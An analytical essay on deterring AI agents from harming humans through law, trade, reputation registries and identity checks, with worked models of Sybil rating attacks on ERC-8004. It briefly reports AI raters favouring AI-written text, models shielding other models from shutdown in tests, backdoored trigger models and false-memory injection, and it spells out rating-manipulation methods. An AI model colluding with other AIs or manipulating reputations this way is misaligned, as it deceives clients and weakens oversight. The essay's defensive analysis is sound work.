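The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that capable AIs would want to keep a law that protects humans. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees need the locals to respect their property, but not to share their values or want their labour. Hanson thinks that if robots settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their investments, however strange the robots' aims are.

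Hanson's follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, responds to the objection that the strong could make an exception and rob the weak. It argues that a majority could do this to retirees today but doesn't, because organising the robbery is difficult and one success makes the next easier to organise, so everyone who took part has to worry about being the next victim. Victims with many ties to the rest of society would also hear of the plan early, retaliate, and suggest other targets. The argument requires robots to stay well integrated with humans and to gain power gradually, obeying the law at each step.

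Human decency might partly explain why people punish harm done to others. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Katja Grace tries to work out what would still hold among agents without empathy. Grace treats law as a commitment by most of the powerful to side with whoever is being dominated. Recruiting a majority to break that commitment is hard when the others punish anyone caught recruiting, and this would be as true of AIs as of humans. An obvious dividing line between two groups could undermine the commitment, because everyone can guess which side everyone else will take without conspiring, and robbing the weaker side can look like a one-off. Grace therefore warns against separate laws or systems for humans and AIs. A registry that counted agents' complaints but not humans' would be such a system.

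Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, argues in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that even once humans no longer do any useful work, the least capable AIs would oppose robbing them, for fear that more capable AIs would rob the least capable ones next. Assadi draws an analogy with Alaska, whose property the other 49 US states could divide up by amending the constitution. Assadi puts that property at about a trillion dollars. The states don't take it, because people everywhere would wonder who was next and would have less reason to work and invest.

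The host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that newer systems will eventually make today's weakest AIs useless too, leaving them with savings and no work. This is a good answer if AIs expect to become obsolete. But if they expect upgrades to keep them productive, and humans can't be upgraded in the same way, they have little reason to see themselves in the humans' position. Assadi questions the assumption that humans can't be upgraded in the same way, but it seems quite likely to hold for some time.

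Even if Hanson and Assadi are right about mass robbery, agents might not punish smaller harms to humans. When the bookkeeping agent sells a customer list, other agents have no reason to fear for their own property. Agents could strictly respect property and still tolerate harms that they don't face themselves, such as bad medical advice or polluted water.

### Trade, courts and something to lose

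Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want the law to give advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They mainly worry about violent conflict between humans and AIs with different goals. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. A side that attacks while the other doesn't gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, so both attack. Enforceable contracts let the two sides trade peacefully and repeatedly instead, and each trade brings each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

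The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein expect that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the players are extremely patient. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, the series is worth 300, and no number of trades is enough. They call their numbers schematic, and bigger gains from trade would make the condition easier to meet, but trade deters an attack only if its discounted value exceeds what the attacker could take.

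Trade also requires that humans have something to sell. An AI that is better than humans at everything might still hire them, just as a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 for a tax return she could do herself in half an hour. Hiring humans makes sense if the AI is short of something they don't use up, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, which humans also need, it may prefer to take the energy. Conflict would also come sooner if trade were expected to stop being profitable at a definite point. Even when trade is worth far more than war, both sides will attack if each expects the other to.

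For everyday harms, a more useful part of the proposal is letting AIs own property and trade, which gives them something to lose. A court can then make an AI pay damages in proportion to the harm, and a regulator can bar it from a line of business. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, possibly including disclosure to regulators and logs of how AIs use computing power. They would not give AIs a general right to privacy or a right to copy themselves, partly because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have a reason to cooperate with humans.

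In this scheme, human courts punish the agents. In an earlier interview, AXRP's *44* (2025), Filan asked Salib whether reputation could do the job of contracts. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot in the ordinary economy but thought that it builds on law. The communities where reputation has worked alone have tended to be small and close-knit, with the same people dealing with one another repeatedly. Legal rights for AIs might therefore make agents easier for humans to punish, but they would not make other agents punish them.

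### What outsiders could withhold

Medieval merchants faced a similar problem when they traded in foreign towns, where locals ran the courts and had good reason to favour their neighbours. The economic historian Avner Greif has described two arrangements that could protect these merchants.

Greif calls the first the community responsibility system. If a merchant from town A failed to pay a merchant from town B, and A's court did nothing, B's court would jail any merchants from A it could find, and seize their goods. Town A could avoid these reprisals by giving up trade with B. If it would lose too much by doing that, its court had a reason to judge B's claims fairly, even if nobody in A cared about strangers.

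Historians dispute how far this system explains the success of the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the 13th century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that public courts enforced contracts there. By the 1260s, officials called fair-wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. Edwards and Ogilvie reject both Greif's account of the fairs and the account of private judges by Milgrom and colleagues. The latter is therefore better evidence that such a system could work in theory than that it worked at the fairs.

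In the cases Edwards and Ogilvie describe, outsiders still got redress through somebody's power to exclude. In 1242–3, Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs. The count of Champagne threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants from the fairs unless the victims were compensated. He could make that threat because he controlled a market Piacenza needed, and he had a motive because the fairs brought him large revenues. Foreign merchants at some fairs could also choose between the count's courts and a town's. Court fees were the towns' only regular income, so a town that treated foreigners badly stood to lose money.

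Greif's other arrangement is the merchant guild, which he analysed with Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast in 1994. The threat was that a ruler might rob visiting traders. When trade has grown to its most efficient size, one more merchant adds almost nothing to its value, so the ruler would lose little if the few merchants he robbed never returned. A boycott by all merchants would hurt him, but it would also make trade with his town more profitable for any merchant who broke it. A guild made the boycott hold by punishing members who broke it. When German trading towns cut off grain to Norway in the 1280s, they expelled Bremen for refusing to take part.

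The café owner has the same problem as the lone merchant. If she stops using the bookkeeping agent, it loses one client. Let h be the share of the agent's future profit that humans can withhold by acting together, and let D be a deposit that a human court can seize. If other agents ignore harm to humans, the deterrence condition becomes

q(hV + D) ≥ G,

where q is now the chance that humans find out and act. With V at $198, q at 0.9 and no deposit, the largest gain that a human boycott deters falls from $178 to about $9 if humans supply only 5% of the agent's business. Adding a $500 deposit raises it to about $459, whatever other agents think of the victims.

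Today humans hold a lot of this power. Many operators have bank accounts and legal names, agents run on rented computers, and an AI company can legally take whatever is in its agent's wallet, according to AXRP's earlier interview with Salib. Tomašev and colleagues also doubt that a completely sealed-off agent economy could be useful, so agents will need to convert their earnings into ordinary money or buy things from humans, and humans can refuse either transaction. This leverage will shrink if agents earn most of their income from one another, or hold it where no court can reach it.

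A boycott also works only if buyers stick to it, and human buyers may be as forgiving of cheats who charge low prices as the simulated clients in Erlei and Meub's markets were. A payment network, an insurer or a regulator could take the guild's role by cutting off an offending agent for everyone at once. Humans could also follow the community responsibility system by making a whole registry pay when one of its members harms an outsider and doesn't compensate them. The registry's other members would then want to keep such agents out. However, honest agents would pay for dishonest ones, and the threat wouldn't work if members could leave and rejoin under new names.

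### Whether AI raters favour AI

We have so far assumed that bystander agents are indifferent to humans. If the rating agents also favor other AI systems, a human's complaint could fail even where the rules give it full weight.

The best-known evidence comes from *AI–AI bias* (Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). Language models chose between products, scientific papers and films based on pairs of descriptions, one written by a human and the other by a model. Each pair was presented in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. GPT-4 preferred items it had described itself 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. Human research assistants chose the same AI-written descriptions 36%, 61% and 58% of the time.

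The human figures help show whether GPT-4 prefers AI-written text because it is better. For papers and films, humans also preferred the AI-written text, and the differences from GPT-4 are modest, at 17 and 12 percentage points. For products, humans preferred the human-written text, and the difference of 53 points is hard to explain by quality. The comparison is rough because there were only 13 human assistants.

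Later work found a similar effect in hiring, where the stakes are higher. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) had models compare résumés written by humans with versions written by models. In simulations covering 24 occupations, candidates whose résumés came from the same model that did the screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own. Simple countermeasures targeting the model's ability to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half. This fits an earlier finding by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024), who trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text and found that their preference for it rose and fell with that ability.

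These findings show a preference for a style of writing, which is different from taking an AI's side. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale (2025) had four models judge statements on contested topics and varied the stated author. The models tended to agree slightly less with a statement when it was attributed to another AI. In some safety tests, models have shielded other models from shutdown, but those tests used scenarios designed to encourage it.

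Even a preference for style alone could hurt the café's customers. If a model settles disputes on the registry, it will read an angry complaint in a customer's own words next to a fluent reply from the bookkeeping agent. Customers could have a model write their complaints, but Laurito and colleagues worry that people would then have to pay for a good model to get equal treatment. The registry could instead have one model rewrite both statements before another judges them. This should remove much of the difference in style, though it might lose some details.

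None of these experiments had a model rate an agent that had harmed someone. Researchers could test this directly at little cost by describing the same misconduct to AI raters many times, changing only whether the victim is a human or another agent, and comparing the scores. People outside the registry would have to run the test, since its members would have little reason to publish a bad result.

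## Whether a record stays attached to the same agent

Suppose the bookkeeping agent sells the café owner's customer list and, this time, the other agents take the customers' side and rate it zero. That afternoon, its operator can register the same software as a new agent with no ratings. A more patient operator can keep the old name and its 140 good ratings, and quietly switch to cheaper software. In both cases, clients can't learn from the record how the software they are hiring has behaved.

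### Names that cost nothing to drop

An ERC-8004 name is almost free. Xiong and colleagues found that 446 batch transactions had registered 15,607 agents on Ethereum, nearly half of the agents there. The largest batch registered 182 agents.

The deterrence condition assumed that an exposed cheat loses all its future earnings, V. An operator that can start again loses only V − N, where N is the value of a fresh name, so the condition becomes

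q(V − N + D) ≥ G.

If clients treat newcomers as well as established agents, N equals V, and without a deposit the record deters nothing. Suppose instead that clients are wary and a newcomer makes no profit on its first 20 jobs. With the bookkeeping agent's $2 profit per job and δ of 0.99, N is about $162 and V is $198. At q = 0.9, the threat of a bad record then deters misconduct worth up to about $32, compared with $178 if the operator couldn't change names.

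Being wary of newcomers works, but it also harms the honest ones. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999), Friedman and Resnick proved that no cleverer convention eliminates this harm. In their model, agents meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the agents. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but an agent can take a new name for free, and nobody can then tell that agent from a real newcomer.

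If names were permanent, agents could keep nearly everybody honest by defecting against anyone who had just cheated. When agents can change names freely, a cheat can avoid this punishment by taking a new one. The agents could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then a single mistake or malicious agent would end cooperation for everyone. A sturdier convention is for established agents to sometimes defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway because they will be established themselves from the next round.

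Suppose established agents exploit newcomers in a share x of the meetings between them. An established agent then expects to earn x(2 − α) more per round than a newcomer. Cheating a cooperator gains it 1 now and costs it that difference in the next round, if it is still in the market, so honesty requires

(1 − α)(2 − α)x ≥ 1.

If agents stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and x has to be about 0.58. A newcomer loses 0.05 on average in its first round, while an established agent earns 1.06. The average payoff across the market is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, so dues lower the average payoff by about 5% compared with full cooperation. If agents stay for only four rounds on average, dues lower it by 14%.

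Friedman and Resnick showed that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better than one that takes from newcomers. Established agents must always do well enough, compared with newcomers, to make starting over under a new identity unattractive, and taking from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap.

A 5% loss is tolerable. The café owner has more reason to worry that dues deter cheating only when the gain is no more than roughly what the dues cost. An agent that can empty a $20,000 account will do so and restart unless rebuilding its position would cost more than $20,000. Dues may also be easier for software to meet than for people. Hu and colleagues warn that an agent could do many small jobs at machine speed and build a track record in hours. So dues need to cost money or take calendar time, because a required number of jobs would not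 be much of an obstacle.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) make a similar point about restarting in *Tempting the Agent*. In their model, the temptation to steal depends on the cost of winning business back, which can be high even if registration is free. An agent handles an amount v for its clients, earns a fee on it, and could steal part of it. Suppose the fee is 5%, the agent could steal half, and recovering afterwards would cost it $100. Stealing would then bring in 0.45v more than the fee. If the agent considers only the current round, it gains from theft once 0.45v exceeds $100, or when clients entrust it with more than about $222. The prospect of future fees can keep it honest above that amount, but this deterrent is weaker if the agent can recover quickly.

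An entry fee could replace dues, but operators differ in wealth. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a dollar matters a hundred times more to poor participants than to rich ones. With α at 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich participant from cheating for a gain of 1. Poor participants would never join, because their whole career is worth only 10.

### Names for sale

An operator can sell an agent along with its good reputation. ERC-8004 agents are transferable tokens, and feedback is recorded under the agent's number, so whoever buys the token also gets the ratings. A transfer clears the address where the agent receives payments, as Xiong and colleagues note, but leaves the ratings in place.

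An operator that shuts down in June but can sell its name in July has a reason to keep its record clean through its last job. Even so, Filipovich (2000) found that trade in names never improved the outcome, and sometimes made it worse, in several model economies where buyers know little about sellers.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name and whose clients can't see when a name is sold. In the model, an active market in names always develops, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. The reason is roughly that if only good firms bought them, clients would pay more to any firm with a good name, so a bad firm could buy one and charge more too.

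An honest buyer might pay up to $198 for the bookkeeping agent's name, since that is what its future business would earn, but a thief who expects to take $500 from the next trusting client can bid more.

Names keep their meaning in these models. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after good work and falls after bad, so owners still have something to protect. But Marvel and Ye, in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (2008), found that when firms can sell their names, good performance earns them less while they are in business and more when they leave. Money later is worth less than money now, so every firm ends up worse off.

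Blockchain transfers are public, whereas Tadelis's model assumes they are hidden. A careful scorer could therefore discard every rating from before a transfer. An owner could get around this by selling the wallet's private key or the company that holds it, since neither sale would appear on the blockchain.

There is little sign so far that agents' reputations are being traded. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, counted 1,961 transfers in roughly two weeks, involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents. But 83% came within about a day and a half of the first registration, when the agents had hardly any reputation to sell. Platforms also register agents in bulk and hand them out. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 agents to separate addresses.

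### Whether there is a lasting agent to rate

Markets run by people also have problems when participants can easily get new names or sell their old ones. Hu and colleagues think language-model agents have a deeper problem that would remain even if every agent had one permanent name. They liken rating such an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, since a different character may appear each time under the same name.

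Hu and colleagues start from eight conditions that a reputation system needs. The rated party has to persist, behave consistently and deal with others repeatedly. Both it and the community have to remember what happened. Others have to be able to observe its conduct and learn from seeing it punished. A bad reputation has to hurt it, and a new identity has to be hard to get. Humans roughly meet these conditions because each of us has one body, which lasts, feels pain and can't be copied. Hu and colleagues argue that four properties of language-model agents undermine these conditions.

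The bookkeeping agent consists of a model, a prompt, some tools, a memory store and the code that connects them, and its operator can change any of these without changing the name. This breaks the condition that the rated party persists. A wallet address or registered name identifies an agent without fixing the parts that determine how it behaves.

Their personas can also be switched, which breaks the condition of consistent behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that assigning a model a persona could make its output up to six times as toxic. Personas can slip even when nobody switches them. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that resumed apparently normal conversation but identified themselves as Claude, the underlying model, instead of their assigned character. That study covered one model family, and an agent that misidentifies itself may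 still keep accurate records. But if an agent's past conduct stops predicting its future conduct, observing it is of little use, and repeated dealings are no longer with the same party.

Agents with detachable memory fail the conditions about remembering, being hurt by a bad reputation and learning from others' punishment. A model's weights don't change while it works, so anything it learns on the job sits in its current context or in a database that the operator can wipe. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been to jail. The agent may write contritely about its crimes, but it loses the lesson if the operator clears the context. Outsiders can also tamper with memory. One attack planted false memories in agents 98% of the time using only ordinary queries.

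Anyone with an agent's files can copy it for almost nothing, so a new identity costs little. If a market bans one copy, the operator can start another in seconds, or run thousands at once. A rival can also imitate a trusted agent by questioning it at length and training a model on the answers, then use the resemblance to win clients.

Hu and colleagues conclude that agents "should not be trusted—they should be watched". They want to tie each agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. Monitors would compare the agent's behaviour with a declared specification as it works, and software would restrict or stop the agent as soon as it deviated. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how these mechanisms would interact in practice.

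### Operators and selection

Deterrence requires an agent to take consequences into account, but not to feel pain or have its weights changed. The claim that a bad reputation has to hurt is therefore the weakest part of this argument. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models helped others far more when news of their behaviour would reach future partners, although their weights stayed fixed throughout, so giving them the relevant information was enough to change how they acted.

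Hu and colleagues say RepuNet, the rating system that raised cooperation among GPT-4o mini agents, worked because the experimenters kept identities and configurations stable and let no attackers in. This is a fair point, but in making it they concede that agents can respond to a reputation under these conditions. The dispute is then about whether an open market can meet them.

Operators also have a reason to fix agents that lose clients. Hu and colleagues accept that this incentive works for today's commercial services, whose operators are easy to find. They expect it to fail as agents hire agents that hire other agents, because the human at the end of the chain may get blamed for conduct they couldn't control. It fails completely for an agent that pays its own server bills and has no owner.

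An ordinary operator can also break the link between a record and the agent that earned it. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's operator replaces its model with a cheaper one whose work deserves a 60. The agent starts with 140 ratings averaging 96, so after 28 more jobs its average is still 90. All 28 clients hired it partly because of work a different model did. The operator cares enough about the score to time the switch for when it is high. Giving recent ratings more weight would make the score fall sooner, but some clients would still receive poor work before it did.

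Selection is a better reply, because it works even if no agent cares about its rating. Suppose half the agents in a market are careful and make a visible error in 2% of jobs, while the other half are careless and do so in 20%. If clients drop any agent after its first visible error, then after ten jobs each, 82% of the careful agents remain but only 11% of the careless ones, so careful agents make up 88% of those left.

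Two things can undo this selection. First, if each dropped agent comes back under a new name with the same software, and clients treat newcomers like everyone else, half the market stays careless. Second, selection acts only on what the software has already done. An operator that changes the model after ten clean jobs still benefits from the old model's record, although the new model hasn't gone through the same selection. Selection also fails to catch a model that behaves well until a particular trigger appears, and Hu and colleagues point out that researchers have built such models.

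Easy copying could help selection, though Hu and colleagues count it only as a weakness. If a thousand agents run exactly the same model, prompt and tools, an error by one is evidence about all of them, so clients could pool the ratings. A human bookkeeper's record is much weaker evidence about other bookkeepers. Pooling requires some way to prove that the agents are the same.

### Tying the record to someone or something

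An agent can't prove who runs it or what software it uses just by saying so, and other agents can't reliably confirm it if they gain from a false answer. Proposed fixes therefore rely on someone outside the agent network. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity link its operator, web endpoint, model or software version, wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. No system does all of this yet. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) finds that the field still lacks a systematic way to link even a responsible user, the agent's code and someone to hold accountable.

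The easiest of these links to make is to a web domain. The Agent Name Service, an open specification still in draft, combines domain names with security certificates and a public log. According to its *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, a client can confirm that an agent belongs to a domain, that its registration is current and that it holds the right cryptographic key. This check stops an impostor from posing as the bookkeeping agent. It relies on the companies that issue domains and certificates, and it doesn't show which model is running or whether the work is any good. A new domain costs a few dollars, so the check alone does little to stop an operator from starting again with a new one.

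Binding the agent to a verified operator goes further. Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version, in which a trusted intermediary gives each person only one name per market. People can still use ordinary, replaceable names, but others will distrust those names. In their model, the scheme restores nearly full cooperation, and newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first.

The intermediary doesn't need to know who uses which name. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to putting a letter and a sheet of carbon paper in a sealed envelope. The intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant later shows the signed letter without the envelope. Digital signatures can work the same way. So clients can hold an operator to its record without learning its legal name, although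 victims who want to sue would need a way to learn it.

For AI agents, the name would have to belong to the operator, since one operator can run any number of agents. A bad record would then follow the operator from one agent to the next. The intermediary has to check each operator's identity against something like passports or a company register, and the protection is only as strong as that check. If the intermediary accepts any registered company, and setting one up costs $200, an operator can get a new name for that price.

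Another draft standard, ERC-8226, described on Ethereum's developer forum, would let a verified person or firm give an agent limited authority. The authority would expire after a set time and have a spending cap, and certain financial tokens would check it before letting the agent move them. This would show who authorised the agent and limit what it could take through those tokens, whatever its rating, but someone would still have to verify the person or firm.

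None of this would reveal that the operator had switched to a cheaper model. A developer on Ethereum's forum objected early on that an agent's signature doesn't cover the language model it uses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes the same criticism of identity schemes more generally, and proposes cryptographically tying an agent's running software to its model and making a human principal liable.

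Configuration attestation is meant to close the gap. The operator publishes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the model, prompt or tools change. A secure chip, or a mathematical proof that keeps the details secret, shows that software with this fingerprint did the job. If the fingerprint changes, scorers can start a new record. Had they done so, the 28 clients would have seen a bookkeeper with no ratings. But clients have to trust the chip's maker or the proof system. If the operator rents a closed model over the internet, clients also depend on the AI company to confirm which version ran.

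Attestation proves that the software is the same, but identical software can behave differently when its inputs change. It is also hard to decide what the fingerprint should cover. The bookkeeping agent's memory changes with every job, so if the fingerprint covers memory, the agent can never collect more than one rating. If the fingerprint leaves memory out, an attacker can plant false memories without changing it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* suggests that the surrounding code matters too, since an agent's sense of who it is can depend on hidden state that doesn't appear in the conversation.

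A less rigid approach is to decide in advance which changes an agent can undergo and still count as the same agent. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests agents against written identity contracts, which specify an agent's lineage and versions and who may approve updates. Under such a contract, an agent could keep its ratings after a routine security fix but lose them if its model were replaced. The models tested sometimes left out parts of the identity they were supposed to maintain, so someone would still need to check that agents follow the contract.

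Operator liability doesn't depend on keeping the agent the same. If the café owner's customers win damages, the operator owes the money whatever it has done to the agent's name or model since. Write L for the amount a court can actually collect. The condition becomes

q(V − N + D + L) ≥ G,

where q is now the chance that the misconduct leads to all of these losses. Suppose the operator can start afresh at no cost, so that V − N is zero, and has posted no deposit. At q = 0.9, a court would have to be able to collect at least $556 to deter a $500 theft.

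Naming a responsible company isn't enough, because a shell company with an empty bank account has an L of zero. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for "algorithmic corporations", which AIs would run and humans would own. These corporations could hold property and defend lawsuits in their own names, so people could identify an owner and seize assets. An ownerless agent would have no assets to seize, but a marketplace could refuse to list any agent without an insured owner, provided the agents don't control who gets listed.

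## Fake identities that rate one another

An operator that can register new names at will can use them to write its own reviews as well as to escape bad ones. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has never had a client, but its operator opens 140 wallets and posts one rating from each, varying the numbers slightly around an average of 96. The café owner's agent would find the same score in the registry as before. At the median fee that Xiong and colleagues measured on Base, the 140 ratings would cost about 38 cents.

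### Why separate names don't prove separate parties

John Douceur gave the Sybil attack its name in 2002 and explained why it is so hard to stop. A computer on a network can identify other participants only by the messages they send, and messages sent under two names can look the same whether they come from two parties or one. The computer can require each name to do something that one party would struggle to do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with a thousand times as much computing power can pass it under a thousand names. Accepting new names on the word of those already accepted doesn't help either, because the attacker can use its first accepted names to vouch for the rest.

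According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Douceur concluded that nobody can prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. An intermediary that verifies operators, as in the last section, would be such an authority, but ERC-8004 has none.

### What is on the ERC-8004 ledger

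Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and feedback event on three blockchains, from the launch in early 2026 until May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
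| Reviewers flagged as coordinated Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose only ratings come from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry fails all four of Xiong and colleagues' conditions for a trustworthy score (see the first section). The table mostly concerns the conditions that ratings come from real interactions and that manipulation costs more than it earns.

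"Evidence of an interaction" here means that the reviewer's file declares a payment or names a task. Almost no files do either. A reviewer might have paid the agent without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also searched the payment records on Base for payments in the dollar-backed currency USDC of the type that x402 uses. (x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for a web service when requesting it.) Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made such a payment to anyone. The others wrote 94.9% of the feedback. Some of them may have paid by another method, but probably not many.

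They recommend requiring every rating to point to a payment that the registry can verify, but this would help less than it seems. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records that declared a proof of payment, the same share as for records with no evidence. The registry doesn't currently check these proofs, but even a genuine one shows only that money moved from one wallet to another, and an operator can pay itself. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the company that processes an x402 payment covers the transaction fee, and that nothing on the blockchain shows who controls the payment. They conclude that interested parties can inflate the number of payments almost for free.

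Faking a rating is also cheap compared with the business it might bring in. Xiong and colleagues traced the income of some agents on Base and found that the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating. These sums are tiny, though, and the study did not try to find out whether any client lost money because of a manipulated score.

### How the shared-funder test works

A new wallet usually needs some currency to pay its first fees, and the blockchain records which account sent that currency. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. When several trails led back to the same account, the researchers flagged those reviewers as a likely coordinated campaign.

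Some of the groups it found are hard to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback on that chain. Nearly three quarters of those ratings were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder posted 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of the ratings were 100.

But the test can also flag unrelated people. If two strangers buy their first cryptocurrency on the same exchange, it may reach them from the same exchange account. The test excludes funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but an exchange usually pays out from an ordinary account. A platform that pays its new users' first fees would also make them look like a ring, and platforms such as Nookplot already register agents in bulk for others. Xiong and colleagues do not estimate how often the test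 is wrong about a reviewer.

The shared-funder test also misses some fakes. In the most blatant case on Base, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards. The test did not cover them because a smart contract had funded them, and the researchers found the operator by tracing the contract's transactions separately. An operator that knows about the test can also evade it by funding each wallet from a different exchange. If scores came to depend on the test, more operators would do this.

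So the true share of coordinated reviewers could be lower or higher than the share in the table. Not all the flagged ratings were flattering. When Xiong and colleagues recalculated the scores of agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, they found that the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some flagged reviewers may be monitoring services that run many wallets and rate whatever they find. Even so, a scorer shouldn't count 20 wallets with one owner as 20 opinions.

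### How far a few ratings can move an average

Suppose an agent has n ratings with mean m, and its operator wants the mean to be τ. One more rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

is enough. With 20 ratings averaging 70, a single rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 70 = 490 raises the mean to 90. The ERC-8004 contract accepts values up to 10³⁸, so 490 is no problem. The same formula works for sabotage. The most-rated agent in the data of Xiong and colleagues had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its score down to zero.

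An obvious fix is to cap ratings at 100. The operator then needs

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. In the example that is 20 × 20/10 = 40 ratings, which cost about 11 cents on Base and $2.20 on Ethereum. Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings to outweigh. Even with the cap, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more rating of 100 to reach a score of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed no more than five. A rival could also hurt an established agent. Ten ratings of zero would bring the bookkeeping agent's average from 96 down to 89.6.

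Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead, because one extreme value can't move it far. To control a median, an attacker has to post about as many ratings as everyone else combined. For the agent with 20 ratings, 21 fake ones are enough, and they cost about 6 cents on Base. The median therefore protects against a few bad raters, but not against a Sybil attacker who can create as many raters as needed. Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting how much each funder, rather than each wallet, can contribute to a score. This would be an improvement, but it depends on the same funding trails.

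### A fake copy of the whole market

A cleverer formula might give more weight to raters who are themselves well rated, or discount groups that only praise one another. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a large class of such formulas can't work. As *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* states their theorem, no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. In the definition given by the computer scientist Jonathan Traupman, a function is symmetric if reputations stay the same when the participants are relabelled. The formula looks only at who rated whom and how highly, and gives nobody special standing. (Trivial formulas are an exception. If everyone always scores 50, fake identities are useless, but so are the scores.)

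The proof works by copying the whole market. Say the formula ranks an honest bookkeeping agent above a dishonest one. The dishonest agent's operator registers a fake counterpart of every participant in the market and has the fakes rate one another exactly as the originals did. The ledger now contains two separate networks of the same shape. Swapping each participant with its counterpart would leave the ledger looking the same, so a symmetric formula has to give the honest bookkeeper and its fake counterpart the same score. The operator now owns an identity that ties with the honest bookkeeper.

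With nine copies, the operator would own nine of the ten identities tied at that level, so a client choosing among them at random would pick a fake nine times in ten. If the formula also ignores parts of the network not connected to the agent being scored, copying doesn't change the honest bookkeeper's score, and the operator's best score rises to match it.

Posting a second copy of all 122,798 feedback records on Base would cost only about $330 at the median fee, plus the cost of registering the fake agents.

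A formula could tell the copy from the original by date, since the copy is always newer, but it would also have to penalize honest newcomers, with the drawbacks that Friedman and Resnick described. A patient operator could also build its copy early and wait until it was no longer new.

### Scores that start from someone trusted

The proof fails if the formula starts from a trust anchor, a party or set of facts assumed to be trustworthy from the outset. The attacker can build a fake twin of the anchor, but the formula still starts from the real one. The rest of the copied market has no link to the real anchor, so it scores zero. Cheng and Friedman showed that some scores of this kind are Sybil-proof.

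Some older defences for social networks, such as SybilGuard and SybilRank, also start from accounts known to be honest and let trust spread a few steps along the links between accounts. They assume that honest accounts are well connected to one another and have few links to fake ones. This assumption suits friendships better than agent markets, because an agent that constantly hires strangers will regularly create links to fakes. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, later work showed that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat some of these defences.

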